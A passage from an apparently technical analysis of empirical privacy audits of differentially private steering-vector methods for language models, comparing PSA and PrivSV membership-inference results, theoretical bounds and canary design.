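The mismatch is easier to see in the error rates. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe privacy by a single number, μ. It means that telling two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. For any attack,

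1 − FNR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. PSA's five noisy layers together give μ = 0.224. At an FPR of 10%, Φ⁻¹ is −1.28, so an attacker can detect the canary in at most Φ(−1.06) of the heads rounds, or about 14%. This limit applies even to someone who has the vector itself and knows every other record. The attack on Llama read only the model's answers, yet it succeeded in 81% of the heads rounds. On Qwen, the limit is about 13% and the attack reached 50%.

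Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The canary may have been in more than one demonstration. About ten copies among the 1,000 would make Llama's error rates possible, but then the 2.0 figure wouldn't apply, because it covers a change to only one demonstration. Another possibility is that the audit reused the same noise in every round. The guarantee holds only if an attacker can't predict the noise, and a threshold could be tuned to noise that never changes. The audit may also have used less noise than the paper states.

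The results without noise point to the first explanation, or to a smaller dataset. One canary in 1,000 demonstrations contributes a thousandth of the average. Such a small change in the vector seems unlikely to raise the share of answers that contain the target from about a third to about a half, which is the increase needed to produce the error rates for Llama at a threshold of 40.

The proof of PSA's guarantee is short and uses standard results, so the fault more likely lies in the audit or the code. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), for example, audited an implementation of private training based on the Opacus software library and found that it leaked more than its claimed guarantee permits. If a careful audit of PSA confirmed the error rates for a single canary, a hospital would have to treat the implementation as broken, regardless of the ε stated in the paper.

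### What PrivSV's audit counted as a member

In the audit by Goel and colleagues, members are demonstrations. The data contains a canary in every round, and the attacker has to work out which one. Yang and colleagues changed this because PrivSV protects the steering vector. In their audit, a member is a vector made from a dataset that contains the canary, and a non-member is one made from a clean dataset. The attacker has to tell whether the dataset contained the canary.

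This makes the rows of their table hard to compare. The error rates for PSA are identical to those Goel and colleagues reported for Qwen, so Yang and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper, where "member" meant something else.

Even taken at face value, the rows don't clearly favour PrivSV. Yang and colleagues write that low attack accuracy is the sign of a successful defence. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker was right 76.5% of the time against PrivSV and 70.5% of the time against PSA. Converting the error rates to μ gives the same order, with 1.5 for PrivSV and 1.3 for PSA. PrivSV has the lower empirical ε only because ε depends on the attacker's most revealing guess.

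Yang and colleagues also argue that PrivSV's high false positive rate gives better protection because it undermines the attacker's confidence. A "yes" is indeed less reliable against PrivSV. If half the vectors are members, it is right 74% of the time, compared with 85% against PSA. But a "no" is more reliable, at 80% against PrivSV and only 65% against PSA. Which matters more depends on the data. Membership in a dataset of cancer patients is sensitive, so a reliable "yes" does more harm in that case.

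Comparing the empirical value with the theoretical 2.0 is also misleading for PrivSV. Its guarantee depends on distance, and one canary usually moves an average very little, so the correct limit could be far below 2.

Much of the privacy protection seems to come from compression. Without noise, PrivSV's empirical ε was 2.7, compared with 5.3 for the ordinary difference in means in the earlier audit. That would make sense if the decoder produces similar vectors whatever code it receives, as the tests with very small codes suggested. The new definition of a member could also explain some of the drop.

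The audit also limits its attacker to reading answers, whereas PrivSV was designed to protect against an untrusted company that would have the vector itself and could examine it directly.

### Why a low result is weak evidence of safety

A successful attack shows that the system leaks at least as much as the attack extracted, but a better attack might succeed where one has failed. An empirical ε is therefore a lower bound on leakage, while a proven ε is an upper bound. A gap between them may mean that the proof is conservative or that the attack is weak, and a single audit isn't enough to tell which.

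The choice of canary can considerably change an audit's result. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusted canary images to make them easier to detect in trained models. With one auditing procedure, this gave lower bounds several times higher than those in earlier research, although the advantage was less consistent under strict privacy settings such as ε = 1.

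An ordinary canary has little influence of its own on a language model, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that a very strange one may be too hard to learn with limited fine-tuning. They had a language model write canaries at high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, so the text was unusual but mostly kept its structure. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on company emails with the canaries mixed in. The temperature that worked best increased with the number of parameters they trained. It was also lower when the attacker tried to reconstruct a canary's text than when the attacker only had to detect it.

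The steering audits used only one kind of canary, an invented name with a trigger word, on one dataset. It isn't clear that this is a hard test for steering. Each record affects the steering vector through its activation difference, so the easiest record to detect should be one whose difference is as long as the clipping threshold allows and points away from all the others. An auditor could search for such records instead of inventing place names. The auditor could also repeat a canary to test how well the method protects a patient who supplied several demonstrations.

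Counting one word can miss leakage too, because a record may slightly change many answers without making any particular word common. Mitchell and colleagues developed a way to detect this in synthetic text. They train a second model on the text and check whether it assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to similar ones that were never in the data. A loss test is useful again here because the second model is trained on the text. The same approach would suit EPSVec, which uses a private steering vector to generate synthetic text.

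PSA and PrivSV appear to be the only steering methods with published audits of this kind. The closest newer work is *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, which makes private task vectors for models that process images. Its experiments measure accuracy but not leakage. At ε = 1, one model correctly answered 50.4% of questions about photographs taken by blind people, compared with 54.6% without noise and about 35% with no demonstrations.

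An audit would be useful there because the noise calculation seems to be off by a factor of two. The method divides the records into 100 groups, limits the length of each group's activations and averages them. The paper assumes that one record can change the average by at most a hundredth of that maximum length. But changing a record could in principle replace a group's activations with their opposite, which would move the average twice as far. PSA's calculation accounts for this. In that worst case, the stated ε of 1 would be about 2.1. An audit could expose the error only if its canary came close to the worst case.
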